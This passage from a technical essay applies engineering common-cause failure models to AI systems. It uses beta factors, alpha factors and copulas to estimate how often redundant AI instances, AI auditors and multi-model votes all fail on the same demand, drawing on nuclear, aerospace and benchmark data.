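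Unlike a beta factor, this approach makes engineers look for actual connections between channels, but they may overlook one. O'Connor's *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* describes Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, on which all three engines failed because missing O-ring seals had let their oil leak out. A passenger jet's engines are about as separate as its components can be, but maintenance staff had made the same mistake on all three. The crew restarted one engine and landed. *Common Cause Failure Modes*, a NASA paper, notes that dissimilar backups are also susceptible to common causes.

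Spacecraft engineers make more use of beta factors. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, estimates that common causes typically account for 10% of all failures and concludes that adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little. *Typical Common Cause?* reports that NASA's risk assessment guide also suggests 10% when no other data are available. The agreement isn't strong evidence, because both figures may come from the same convention.

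The best number of units depends on each unit's failure rate as well as on β. Hark, Britton and colleagues studied this relationship for pairs of components in launch vehicles. Under the beta-factor formula, if each unit has a 10% chance of failing during a mission and β is 10%, all units fail on 1.8% of missions with two units, 1.1% with three and 1.0% with four. A third unit is worth considering here, but it made almost no difference in the earlier example, where the failure probability was 0.001.

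Nuclear data suggest that no single figure suits all equipment. If plants test both components of a pair at the same time, the NRC's alpha factors imply a beta factor of about 2% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start and at least 25% for clogged intake screens. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, a NASA study, examines the use of these factors in aerospace systems. The factors depend on assumptions about how nuclear plants test their equipment, but a rocket that flies once has no comparable test schedule.

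### Redundant control software

Nuclear plants are replacing older control equipment with digital systems, and the NRC would like common-cause numbers for the digital systems too. In fiscal year 2024, it asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could provide those numbers. The work was still unfinished in July 2026, and Ma and colleagues give no values.

Ma and colleagues distinguish two problems that engineers often confuse. An *internal* common-cause failure affects redundant parts of the digital system, for example when four channels run the same program and all fail to shut down the reactor. In an *external* one, a single digital failure disables several pieces of equipment, such as the pumps and valves that one controller operates. They argue that the external kind isn't a common-cause failure in the usual sense. Engineers know which equipment the controller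 operates, so they can include the connection in the fault tree without estimating a factor.

The internal kind needs an estimate, but factors for pumps and valves don't apply to it. About 99% of failures in motor-driven pumps involve only one pump of a pair, largely because parts wear or break at different times. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy has the same faults. If redundant channels receive the same input, a fault that stops one will normally stop the others, as happened on Ariane 5. If each channel has its own sensors, small differences between the inputs may keep some of them running. The beta factor for a software fault could therefore be close to 100% in one system and much lower in another that runs the same program.

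Past failures are also a poorer guide for software. Engineers replace a worn pump with one that will wear in much the same way, so old failures remain relevant. After a software failure, they usually correct the fault in every copy, so the failure record describes a program no longer in use. Regular testing also helps less. A monthly test can show that a pump has deteriorated, but repeating a test with the same input on unchanged software normally gives the same result.

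Engineers can't estimate a beta factor from lists of software failures alone. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 by whether the software gave wrong output or none. The distinction is useful for design because a backup can more easily take over from a computer that has gone silent than from one that keeps giving wrong output. But a beta factor also requires a count of the failures that affected only one channel, and these seldom become known as incidents.

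The IEC checklist in Annex D doesn't solve the problem either, because it covers only hardware failures. Shorthill and colleagues have therefore modified the beta-factor method for software. Their version lets a component belong to several groups, so a channel can share its program with some channels and its data source with others. They developed it partly because there is too little operating data to estimate the factors directly. This lack of data also makes their results hard to check.

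## Can a beta factor be estimated for AI instances?

A beta factor for AI instances is easy to calculate once someone has marked their answers to the same questions. The result is much harder to apply elsewhere, because it changes with the questions, the models and the size of the group. The values that researchers have used for AI reviewers and voting systems are assumptions or conversions from other studies, and there seems to be no public record of field failures to check them against. Even so, an assumed beta factor can show when adding more copies stops helping.

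### From pumps to questions

To apply the engineers' models, we treat a wrong output on a demand as a component failure, and the instances that face the same demand as the redundant group. The record of failure events becomes a *graded matrix*, a table showing which instance got which question right. Suppose three instances answer the same 100 questions and all are right on 92 of them. These are the other eight:

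| Question | A | B | C | Instances that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | 1 |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | 1 |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | 1 |
| 4 | right | right | wrong | 1 |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | 1 |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | right | 2 |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | 2 |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 3 |

Exactly one instance failed on five of the eight questions, exactly two failed on two questions, and all three failed on one. The alpha factors are therefore 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. Seven of the 12 individual failures in the matrix were on questions that another instance also failed, so β = 7/12, or 0.58. Each instance fails on 4% of questions. Under the beta-factor model, all three would fail together on 0.58 × 4%, or 2.3%, but they did so on only 1%. As with the pumps, the model overstates the joint failure rate because it leaves out causes that affect only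 some of the group.

A graded matrix is in some ways better than a plant's failure record. It includes the questions that no instance failed, and every instance was given every question, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how often the group was at risk or which test schedule applied.

High failure rates cause a problem that engineers seldom have. Pumps fail so rarely that two coincidental failures on one demand are negligible. But two independent AI instances that each fail on 40% of questions will both fail on 16%, and counting those as common-cause failures would give a β of 0.40 when the true value is zero. If we assume that a shared cause always defeats both instances, we can remove the coincidences with

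P(no shared failure) = P(A right) × P(B right) / P(both right)

For the two independent instances, this probability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.36 = 1, so the shared part is zero. In general, the shared part is one minus this probability, and β is the shared part divided by the average failure rate.

Bhardwaj and colleagues published the counts needed for this calculation. In their main experiment, Mistral Small 24B handed its work to a second agent on 6,000 tasks in each of three conditions.

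| Second agent | At least one failed | Both failed | α_2 | β (95% interval) | β without coincidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,418 | 2,177 | 0.90 | 0.95 (0.94–0.95) | 0.95 |
| Different model, same vendor | 3,112 | 2,289 | 0.74 | 0.85 (0.84–0.86) | 0.84 |
| Different vendor | 2,501 | 1,987 | 0.79 | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) | 0.88 |

These values are about 40 times the 2% that nuclear data imply for motor-driven pumps failing to start. Some of the difference may come from errors that spread in the handoff. But when two instances of the same model worked separately on the same 1,281 tasks, their α_2 was 0.83, which gives a β of 0.91 (0.89–0.93).

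A smaller run with a stronger first agent, Grok 4.5, shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of models. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on all of those and another 80. All of Grok's failures were therefore joint failures, compared with 29% of the second agent's. Pooling the two agents gives a β of 0.45, which doesn't match the share of joint failures for either one.

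### A beta factor from shared components

Ghanem and Al-Bander start from the components that an AI system and its AI auditor share, such as the model, tools, safety filters and host. Each shared component has some probability of making both miss the same fault. If these probabilities are γ₁, γ₂ and so on, and the components act independently, the probability that at least one of them does so is

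γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)...

For example, a shared model that hides 3% of faults from both and a shared tool that hides 2% give a γ of 4.9%. When no shared component is to blame, the system and the auditor each miss the fault independently with probability q. The miss rate of either one, its beta factor and the correlation between their misses are then

p = γ + (1 − γ)q

β = γ / p

ρ = γ(1 − q) / p

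Nobody has measured the component probabilities, so Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate them from a correlation. They take Kohli's finding that nine judges provide about two effective votes, which implies a ρ of about 0.44, and assume a miss rate of 10%. The probability that two judges both miss a fault is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.44 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.9%. Solving the equations gives γ = 4.6% and q = 5.6%, so β is 0.046/0.10, or 0.46.

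The assumed miss rate hardly affects this result. With the same correlation, β would be 0.44 at a miss rate of 1% and 0.53 at 30%. The choice of correlation matters more. Kohli's four tests gave average correlations from 0.33 to 0.44, which correspond to beta factors from 0.35 to 0.47 at a 10% miss rate, so Ghanem and Al-Bander's figure is near the top of the range. The judges assessed short texts rather than an agent's work, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer indicative. They also concede that 4.6% is the largest shared part compatible with the two inputs. The same inputs would fit a model in which no fault defeats every reviewer.

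Ghanem and Al-Bander compare 0.46 with the beta factors of 0.005 to 0.05 in IEC 61508 and call the difference an order of magnitude. The range matches the standard's checklist for control electronics. They describe it as the range for *diverse* electronics, but the checklist gives the upper end to designs that score lowest on it. The checklist also covers only hardware, whereas a fault that two AI reviewers both overlook is more like a software error.

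The reactor shutdown system examined in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, is a closer comparison. This digital system has eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions. The analysts had too little failure data to estimate beta factors, so they graded the design with a scoring method that later became part of the Unified Partial Method. The scoring method's beta factors for hardware go no higher than 0.3. For software, the analysts extended the scale to 0.999 and gave more weight to diversity and human factors.

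| Group that a shared cause disables | β for hardware | β for software |
|---|---|---|
| All eight processors | 0.045 | 0.429 |
| The two processors in one division | 0.123 | 0.568 |

Each processor belongs to both groups, so the fractions of its failures due to shared causes in each group are added together. For software, they total 99.7%. AI reviewers from seven model families, with a β of 0.46, are much less dependent than identical programs but far more dependent than well-separated hardware. However, the software values are judgements and are sensitive to small changes in grading. If the analysts had graded separation one step worse for the group of eight, its β would also have been 0.568, and shared causes would have accounted for an impossible 114% of failures.

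Ghanem and Al-Bander use their beta factors to compare audits of an imaginary purchasing agent, which matches invoices to orders and flags exceptions. They assume a β of 0.90 for an auditor with the same model and tools, which then catches 9.9% of the faults that the purchasing agent missed. An auditor using a different vendor's model, for which they assume a β of 0.46, catches 50.9%. They also assume that an internal audit team reports only 60% of what its AI auditor finds, so an audit with the same model family finds and reports 5.9% of the missed faults. This figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when β is varied from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%.

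The value for the same model is close to the 0.91 to 0.95 in the experiments of Bhardwaj and colleagues, but the value for different vendors is much lower than the 0.89 in their handoff experiment. If 0.89 applied to audits, changing the vendor would raise the catch rate to only about 11%. The tasks differed too much to show which value is better, and Ghanem and Al-Bander state that the beta factor for AI auditing remains unmeasured. They propose planting known faults in test agents and estimating a separate β, with an interval, for each kind of fault and each pair of system and auditor.

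### A vote on chemical hazards

Tunctürk and colleagues applied an assumed shared fraction to their experiment with hazard statements. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B) each read the European Chemicals Agency's pages on nine substances ten times, producing 267 valid runs. A vote kept each statement that at least two models reported.

Tunctürk and colleagues define the shared fraction, g, relative to the strongest model. If that model fails with probability θ_min, a shared cause makes all three models fail with probability g × θ_min, so g is the beta factor of the strongest model only. They varied g from 0 to 1 and did not measure it. They assumed that 80% of substances in use have several hazard statements and that the voting step fails on 0.1% of demands. The ranges below are not confidence intervals but show how the estimates vary with the choice of prior.

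| System | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05%–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.2%–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9%–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated with no shared cause | 3.6%–6.2% |
| Vote, calculated with a shared fraction of 1 | 3.6%–7.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its actual results | 1.2%–5.0% |

The vote failed once in 90 runs. It did much better than the two weaker models but did not clearly beat GPT-5-mini, which never failed in the test.

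Raising the shared fraction from 0 to 1 adds only one percentage point to the upper estimate because the calculation ties the shared part to GPT-5-mini, which almost never fails. On substances with several statements, a shared cause can account for at most about 6% of Qwen's failures, even at a shared fraction of 1. Dependence could matter more than this suggests, because the calculation leaves out causes that make Gemini and Qwen fail but not GPT-5-mini, and two wrong models are enough to decide the vote. On these substances, Gemini failed in 10% of runs and Qwen in 43%. Both would fail together in 4% of runs if their failures were independent, and in 10% if Gemini failed only where Qwen did. A sensitivity analysis for this system should therefore also vary the dependence between Gemini and Qwen.

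We can't tell from the test how strong that dependence is. Independence predicts about three runs out of 70 in which both Gemini and Qwen fail, and none occurred. This is only weak evidence that the two tend to fail on different substances, because Gemini failed on just one of the seven substances and Qwen on three. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that the probability of no overlap would be 4/7 by chance alone. The 95% interval for the share of failures that are joint runs from 0% to 9% if we treat the 37 failures as separate events, but from 0% to 60% if we count the four substances instead.

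The vote's only failure came from a server error, which the calculation leaves out. The error removed Gemini's answer, so the voting rule required the other two models to agree, and the vote lost a statement that Qwen had omitted. The combining step can also limit the benefit of redundancy. If that step failed on 5% of demands, the system would fail on at least 8.3%, and the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

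Tunctürk and colleagues suggest estimating the shared fraction from how the models disagree on new demands. Someone would still have to mark the answers, because disagreement can't reveal when all three models make the same mistake.

### Why the number doesn't travel well

A pump that has to start does the same job every time, but a language model handles many kinds of demand. Suppose two instances each fail on 1% of ordinary questions and 90% of a certain kind of trick question, and their failures are independent within each kind. In the table, every joint failure still counts towards β.

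| Share of trick questions | One instance fails | Both fail | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.09% | 0.08 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.43 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 0.74 |

The instances are identical in all three rows, yet β varies ninefold. An analyst could estimate the joint failure rate separately for each kind of question and weight the results by the operational profile. This works only if the analyst knows the kinds in advance and has observed enough failures on each. A benchmark that contains no trick questions would give a β close to 0.01.

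Group size also makes estimation difficult, because engineering tables cover pairs and small groups, while an operator can run thousands of copies of one model. Chen's graded matrix covers 67 models and 330 mathematics problems, 17 of which every model failed. A full set of alpha factors for that group would have 67 values, estimated from at most 330 events.

Analysts can replace the long list of alpha factors with a formula that needs only one or two numbers, but the choice of formula then determines much of the answer. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), which covers systems whose components can fail simultaneously, sets six models of shared failure to the same beta factor for a pair. One of the six can't represent a beta factor above 0.59 for a pair, so it would not suit the copies that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. The other five accept any value, so a pair's beta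 factor alone doesn't determine which of them to use for a thousand copies. Large groups of instances also seldom face the same demand. When they serve different users, it is better to model the number of failures per day than a beta factor.

AI models also change before a long failure record can accumulate. The current nuclear estimate for motor-driven pumps that fail to start rests on four joint events from 15 years of operation. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change, and that engineers must retest whatever a change affects. A company that replaces its model every six months would restart its record thirty times in those 15 years.

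But AI developers can repeat a marked test on every new version, which plant operators can't do with a pump they haven't installed yet. Developers can also use the old version's alpha factors as a prior for the new one. Trying a range of priors, as Troffaes and colleagues recommend, would show how much a conclusion depends on assuming that the new version resembles the old.

Repeated testing can't replace a record of failures in use, and language models seem to have no public counterpart to the nuclear database. Pan and colleagues observe that reports of AI incidents usually omit the number of tasks performed, so nobody can calculate incident rates from them. They say that registries of deployed systems, task-hours and tool calls have yet to be built. To estimate a beta factor, a registry would also have to record which instances faced the same demand and which of them succeeded.

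Self-driving cars are a partial exception. Companies that test them in California report the miles driven and each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 such events from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. After they allowed for mileage and gradual improvement, Pony AI's monthly counts varied about three times as much as independent events would, and Waymo's about twice as much, but those of Cruise and Zoox varied hardly more than expected. Either a common cause or a month of difficult routes could produce such clusters. The reports also don't show whether a second car with the same software would have failed in the same situation, which we would need to know to estimate a beta factor.

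### What an assumed beta factor can show

An operator who can't measure β can still calculate the consequences of several plausible values. The table below shows how often every instance misses the same fault, using Ghanem and Al-Bander's common-shock model and assuming that each instance misses 10% of faults.

| β | One instance | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.001% |
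| 0.05 | 10% | 1.4% | 0.59% | 0.50% |
| 0.46 | 10% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

If β is 0.90, the second instance removes only a tenth of the misses and the third almost none. At 0.46, adding a second instance is useful, but there is no useful gain from a third. The third instance would halve the remaining misses only if β were below about 0.07. Every value from the agent experiments is far higher, so an operator with similar agents could decide against a third instance without knowing whether β is 0.5 or 0.9.

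That conclusion assumes that a shared cause defeats every instance. If many shared causes defeat only some instances, a third or fourth copy will catch more than the table indicates. A careful analysis would therefore vary this assumption along with β.

The same method can compare running more copies with other uses of the computing budget. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a choice between a majority vote among several agents and a single agent with the whole budget. In its common-shock version, all agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise succeed or fail independently. If each agent fails with probability ε < 1/2, the vote's failure probability approaches ρε as the number of agents grows.

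In one of its examples, an agent with an ordinary budget fails on 16% of tasks, and the rate falls towards 8% as the budget grows. A large vote beats this only if ρ is below about 0.5. With Chen's correlations, the vote's failure rate would level off at 13% for copies of one model (ρ = 0.80) and 7% for different models (ρ = 0.42), so longer thinking would beat more copies but not a mixed panel. The failure curve is invented, but an operator could replace it with one measured on the actual tasks.

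Sometimes such an analysis shows that the exact beta factor hardly matters. In the study of the reactor shutdown system, the analysts calculated that a shared software failure would disable all eight processors on 80 demands in a million. Yet the whole system fails on only 1.3 demands in a million, and more than 95% of those failures come from a shared mechanical failure of the control rods. The fault tree must therefore combine the software failure with the failure of some backup, such as operators who can shut down the reactor by hand. Even if every software failure disabled all eight processors, they would fail together only 2.3 times as often, and the backup would still have to fail before the whole system did.

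## Can pairwise correlation tell how often all models fail at once?

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all models fail at once if there are three or more of them. Two pools of models can have the same error rates and the same correlation between every pair, yet differ widely in their *all-wrong rate* (W), the probability that every model fails on the same demand. Estimating W from pairwise data requires an assumption about failures shared by three or more models, and the usual assumption may predict too few of them. In a 2026 test, 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about twice as many as estimated from the pairwise correlations. This result comes from one preprint, and faulty questions could account for part of it.

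The all-wrong rate, W, limits what any combination of models can achieve. Chen, who ran this test, points out that neither a vote nor a *router* (a program that chooses which model answers each question) can be right when every model is wrong, so each can be right on at most 1 − W of demands. The best of the 67 models solved 83.6% of the problems and W was 5.2%, so even a perfect choice of model for every problem would have added only 11.2 percentage points.

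### The same pairs with different joint failures

Suppose that each of three models is wrong on half of all demands. The errors of any two are independent, so each pair is wrong together on a quarter of demands. At least three different pools fit this description:

| Models that are wrong | Pool 1 | Pool 2 | Pool 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Only B | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
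| Only C | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| A and C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| All three (W) | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In every pool, the rows in which any given model is wrong add up to 1/2, and the rows in which any given pair of models are both wrong add up to 1/4. Every pairwise correlation, Pearson or tetrachoric, is therefore zero, and the effective number of votes is three in each pool. But W is 0 in Pool 1, 1/8 in Pool 2 and 1/4 in Pool 3.

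Only the models in Pool 2 are fully independent. In Pool 1, C is wrong exactly when one of A and B is wrong and the other is right. A's result alone doesn't help predict C's, but A's and B's results together determine it. Data on pairs can't show this dependence, however many demands they cover. Chen uses Pools 1 and 3 to prove that pairwise correlations don't determine W, and notes that this is a classical fact of probability theory.

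A low W doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote either. In Pool 1, the models never all fail together, yet the majority is wrong on 3/4 of demands, compared with only 1/4 in Pool 3.

These pools are artificial, but more realistic numbers also leave a wide range. If three models each fail with probability p, and every pair fails together with probability d, then W can be anywhere between

max(0, 2d − p) and min(d, 1 − 3p + 3d)

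In the earlier comparison of measures, models A and B each failed on 10% of questions and both failed on 4%. If a third model also failed on 10%, and shared 4% with A and 4% with B, all three could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 4% of questions.

Measuring larger groups narrows the range. Bhardwaj and colleagues used a linear program to find the lowest and highest probabilities compatible with a set of measurements. For systems of four agents, they first used the success rates of single agents and pairs to bound the probability that all four succeed. Adding the success rates of every group of three shrank that range by 86%.

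### A rare event that defeats every model

Suppose that on 1% of demands something makes every model fail, such as a corrupted document that they all read. On the other 99%, each model fails 5% of the time, independently of the others. Then

P(one model fails) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

P(two models fail) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05² = 0.0125

ρ = (0.0125 − 0.0595²) / (0.0595 × 0.9405) = 0.16

This correlation is lower than almost all of those measured between language models. But the probability that all m models fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05^m, so W never falls below 1%, however many models the operator adds.

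An analyst who knows only the pairwise figures might try to estimate W with a *copula*. This is a mathematical rule that combines the models' separate error rates into a probability for every combination of errors. It lets the analyst set how often each model fails separately from how strongly the failures coincide. The most familiar kind, the Gaussian copula, uses the same hidden normal scores as the tetrachoric correlation. If all pairs are equally correlated, each model's score on a demand is

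score = √r × shared difficulty + √(1 − r) × the model's own luck

Shared difficulty and luck both follow a standard normal distribution, and r is the tetrachoric correlation. A model fails if its score exceeds a threshold. In the example, r must be 0.41 to match the rate at which two models fail together. The copula then gives the following predictions for larger pools.

| Models | Actual W | W predicted by the Gaussian copula |
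|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 1.01% | 0.43% |
| 5 | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.014% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 0.00003% |

The prediction is exact for two models but 70 times too low for ten. The difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen model fails on demand x, explains why. The probability that m randomly chosen models all fail on x is θ^m, and W is the average of θ^m over all demands. Pairwise data give only the averages of θ and θ². As m grows, θ^m falls towards zero unless θ is exactly 1, so W approaches the share of demands on which every possible model fails. That share is 1% in the example but zero under a Gaussian copula, which gives every model some chance of succeeding on any demand. When θ = 0.9, two models both fail 81% of the time, but 67 models all fail only 0.09% of the time.

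Collecting more data doesn't correct a badly chosen copula. In a three-agent example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, a Gaussian copula puts the probability that all three succeed at 0.39, but the same pairwise data are also compatible with 0.33. If 0.33 is the true value, a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around 0.39. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that as the sample grows, a lower confidence limit calculated this way will almost certainly end up above the true value.

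### Sixty-seven models on mathematics problems

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that are not multiple choice. The models ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models. All 67 failed the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model answered, so W, the share of problems that every model failed, was 0.052 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.081).

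Chen estimated the tetrachoric correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs and fitted a Gaussian copula to all of them. This copula predicted a W of 0.023, or about 8 problems instead of the observed 17. A simpler copula, with every pair set to the average correlation of 0.78, predicted 0.021. The observed W was 2.5 times that (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

The larger copula doesn't quite match the pairwise data. No set of normal scores can have all 2,211 estimated correlations at once, so Chen used the nearest correlations that are mathematically possible. This lowered the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74, which he acknowledges may exaggerate the gap. The effect could be considerable, since the same reduction would lower the simpler copula's prediction by roughly a third.

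Chen also tried a *Clayton copula*, which makes extreme scores much more likely to occur together than a Gaussian copula does. After he matched it to the average rate at which pairs failed together, it predicted a W of 0.026, still only half the observed rate. So the Gaussian copula's treatment of extremes doesn't fully explain the gap.

He attributes the gap to a group of problems that all the models fail, as in the common-shock example. The data fit this explanation but can't show that every model, including untested ones, would fail those problems. If a typical model fails a problem 99.9% of the time, all 67 models would fail it about 94% of the time, and another model might still solve it.

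The gap grew with the size of the pool, as it would with a common shock. Chen drew 60 random groups of models at each size and divided the observed W by the simpler copula's prediction. The ratio rose from 1.0 for pairs, where the copula fits by design, to 2.5 for all 67 models. The larger groups share most of their models and all groups use the same problems, so they are not independent evidence. Chen also gives a range of 2.1 to 2.7 for groups of 67, but 67 models form only one such group, so it is unclear what that range measures.

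He found gaps on two other tests as well.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | W (95% interval) | Observed W ÷ simpler copula's prediction (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 0.052 (0.030–0.081) | 2.5 (1.7–3.4) |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 298 | 13 | 0.044 (0.023–0.073) | 8.3 (4.5–16) |
| Contest programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 0.079 (0.026–0.176) | 3.1 (1.5–6.2) |

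The ratio for MATH-Hard looks large mainly because its average tetrachoric correlation was lower (0.69), which lowers the prediction. With a correlation of 0.78, the ratio would be 3.3. MATH-Hard and MATH-500 also contain the same type of problem, so their results aren't independent evidence.

The programming test is more independent, but it provides little evidence. When Chen fitted a copula to all the pairs, it predicted that all the models would fail on about three problems. They all failed on five, so the ratio of observed to predicted fell to 1.7.

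The average Pearson correlation was 0.53 on MATH-500 and 0.27 on the programming test, yet W was higher on the programming test. The two tests are not cleanly comparable, because the programming test used a smaller pool of models and its problems were very hard for them. Still, judging by average correlation would have wrongly identified MATH-500 as the test where all the models were more likely to fail at once.

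### A 32-fold gap from the wrong correlation

In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen found a 32-fold gap on MATH-500, most of which he later traced to his calibration. A Gaussian copula needs the correlation between the hidden scores, but he had given it the Pearson correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results. On MATH-500, the Pearson correlation averaged 0.53 and the tetrachoric correlation averaged 0.78. With 0.53, the copula predicts a W of 0.0016, and 0.052 is 32 times that.

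It is easy to give a copula the Pearson correlation when it needs the tetrachoric one, because both are correlations between the same two models. The mistake is also easy to detect, because a correctly calibrated copula has to reproduce how often two models fail together. In the common-shock example, the Pearson correlation is 0.16 and the tetrachoric is 0.41. A copula with a correlation of 0.16 predicts that two models fail together on 0.62% of demands, half the true rate of 1.25%. The error grows with the size of the pool. On the programming test, the same mistake would have produced a 17-fold gap instead of a threefold one.

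### The same questions with and without options

Chen also tested whether question format affects W, using the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. In multiple-choice form, none of 130 questions was missed by all 52 models. He then removed the options and asked 18 models to answer in their own words. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions that had a complete set of graded answers, so W was 0.127 (95% interval 0.062 to 0.220), compared with about zero for the same questions with options. For the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

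Chen concludes that all-wrong results depend more on whether a task is open-ended than on its subject. Guessing on multiple-choice questions probably explains much of the difference, as it could have in the test on Colombian law. If 11 models guess independently among four options, they all miss only 4% of the time. Correct guesses lower W but don't help an operator, who can't tell which model guessed correctly. A W measured on multiple-choice questions is therefore likely to be too low for open-ended work.

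But multiple choice doesn't always bring W close to zero. In another of Chen's tests, fifteen models all failed the same 6 of 200 MMLU-Pro questions, and Kohli's nine judges all failed the same 51 of 1,000 items, which had only three possible labels. Guessing prevents all-wrong results only if the models guess differently, and they often favour the same wrong option.

### A closer fit in smaller pools

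Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, reached the opposite conclusion and consider the Gaussian copula an appropriate model of language models' errors. They turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false ones by asking whether a particular option was the answer. Twelve models judged 8,366 of these from MedMCQA, a medical test, and 13 models judged 10,000 from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The researchers fitted a Gaussian copula to pairs of models and simulated how many models would be wrong on the same question. The simulated counts closely matched the real ones.

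The two findings are compatible. The gap Chen found grows with pool size, so it should be much smaller for a dozen models than for 67. Turkmen and colleagues also judged the fit by comparing charts of the whole distribution, where an error in the rarest outcomes is hard to see. Finally, a model that guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, which makes all-wrong results less likely.

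Turkmen and colleagues also use the copula for a different purpose, to find how well a very large panel can do. If all models have the same error rate ε and every pair has the tetrachoric correlation r, then even the best way of combining an unlimited number of yes-or-no answers is wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the average values from MedMCQA (ε = 0.254 and r = 0.55), the panel would still be wrong on about 19% of questions. This doesn't contradict Chen's point that a Gaussian copula drives W to zero. A large majority is wrong wherever θ exceeds one half, while W counts only the demands on which no model at all is right.

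Pairwise correlation can predict the majority vote's error rate much better than it predicts W. In the common-shock example, the formula predicts that a very large panel's majority is wrong on 0.7% of demands, and the true figure is 1%. For W, it predicts zero. But pairwise correlation doesn't always predict the vote well. In the three-model pools, the majority's error rate varied from 1/4 to 3/4 even though the pairwise correlations were the same.

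### Choosing models by counting joint failures

Anyone who has the graded answers can count joint failures directly instead of estimating them from pairs. Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026), in *CopRoute*, used such counts to decide which models to call when the aim is to get at least one correct answer. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one that correctly answers the most questions that all the earlier ones missed. They compared this order with several alternatives, each time calling enough models to meet the same limit on the risk that all of them miss.

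| How the models were ordered | Extra calls per question, compared with counting |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 1.8–2.0 |
| Double-fault rate | 1.1–1.6 |
| Error correlation | 5.5–6.3 |
| Random | 7.2–7.8 |

The figures are averages over ten datasets and pools of different sizes, and the ranges cover two stopping rules. Error correlation did little better than chance. The double-fault rate is also measured on pairs but performed far better, so the use of pairs isn't the whole explanation. A likely reason is that the double-fault rate reflects how often the models fail, while two poor models can have a low error correlation. In pools of 100 models, the disadvantage of error correlation shrank to about one call.

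Counting joint failures also has a limit, because there may be few of them. Kasa and colleagues tried adjusting their method's predicted risk for the number of questions that all the selected models had missed. For large groups of models that number was small, and the adjustment usually changed nothing or made the results worse.

### Could faulty questions produce all-wrong results?

If an answer key is wrong, the grader rejects every correct answer, and few models will match the mistaken key by chance. A wrong key is therefore a common shock that comes from the test rather than the models. It would produce the pattern Chen found, with a gap that widens as the pool grows.

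On MATH-500, Chen observed about nine more all-wrong problems than the copula predicted, which is 3% of the 330. Grading faults in slightly more than 3% of the problems could explain the whole gap, whether the answer key was wrong or the grader rejected the form of a correct answer. Such faults tend to be concentrated among the questions that every model fails. In the test on Colombian law, three of the five all-wrong questions were faulty or disputed.

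Chen found one serious grading error. His first grader took the first letter it recognised in a reply as the answer, so the measured accuracy of one wordy model, Llama-4-Maverick, was off by 26 percentage points. He replaced the grader and regraded all the saved replies. Regrading corrects misread replies but can't detect errors in the answer key.

The programming test is better protected against grading errors. Chen kept only problems for which his grader accepted a known correct solution, and allowed three times the official time limit because the models wrote in Python, a slow language. This excludes problems that no program could pass, though a correct program that works differently from the known solution might still fail.

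The free-response GPQA result depends heavily on the grading. Five language models judged each answer by majority vote, and all 18 models failed the same 10 of the 79 questions. That number would have been 3 if one favourable judge had been enough, and 19 if all five had been required to accept an answer. Removing the options may also have made some questions unclear, such as those that ask which of several statements is true. On the other hand, Chen left out 51 questions because at least one model's answer was cut short or missing. Those questions were harder on average, so the true W could be higher.

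Chen's study is a single-author preprint, and its results for MATH-500, MATH-Hard, contest programming and free-response GPQA rest on only 45 questions in total that every model got wrong. Chen has released the graded answers, so others can identify those questions, 17 of which are from MATH-500, and check them by hand.

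## How much testing would it take to measure rare joint failures?

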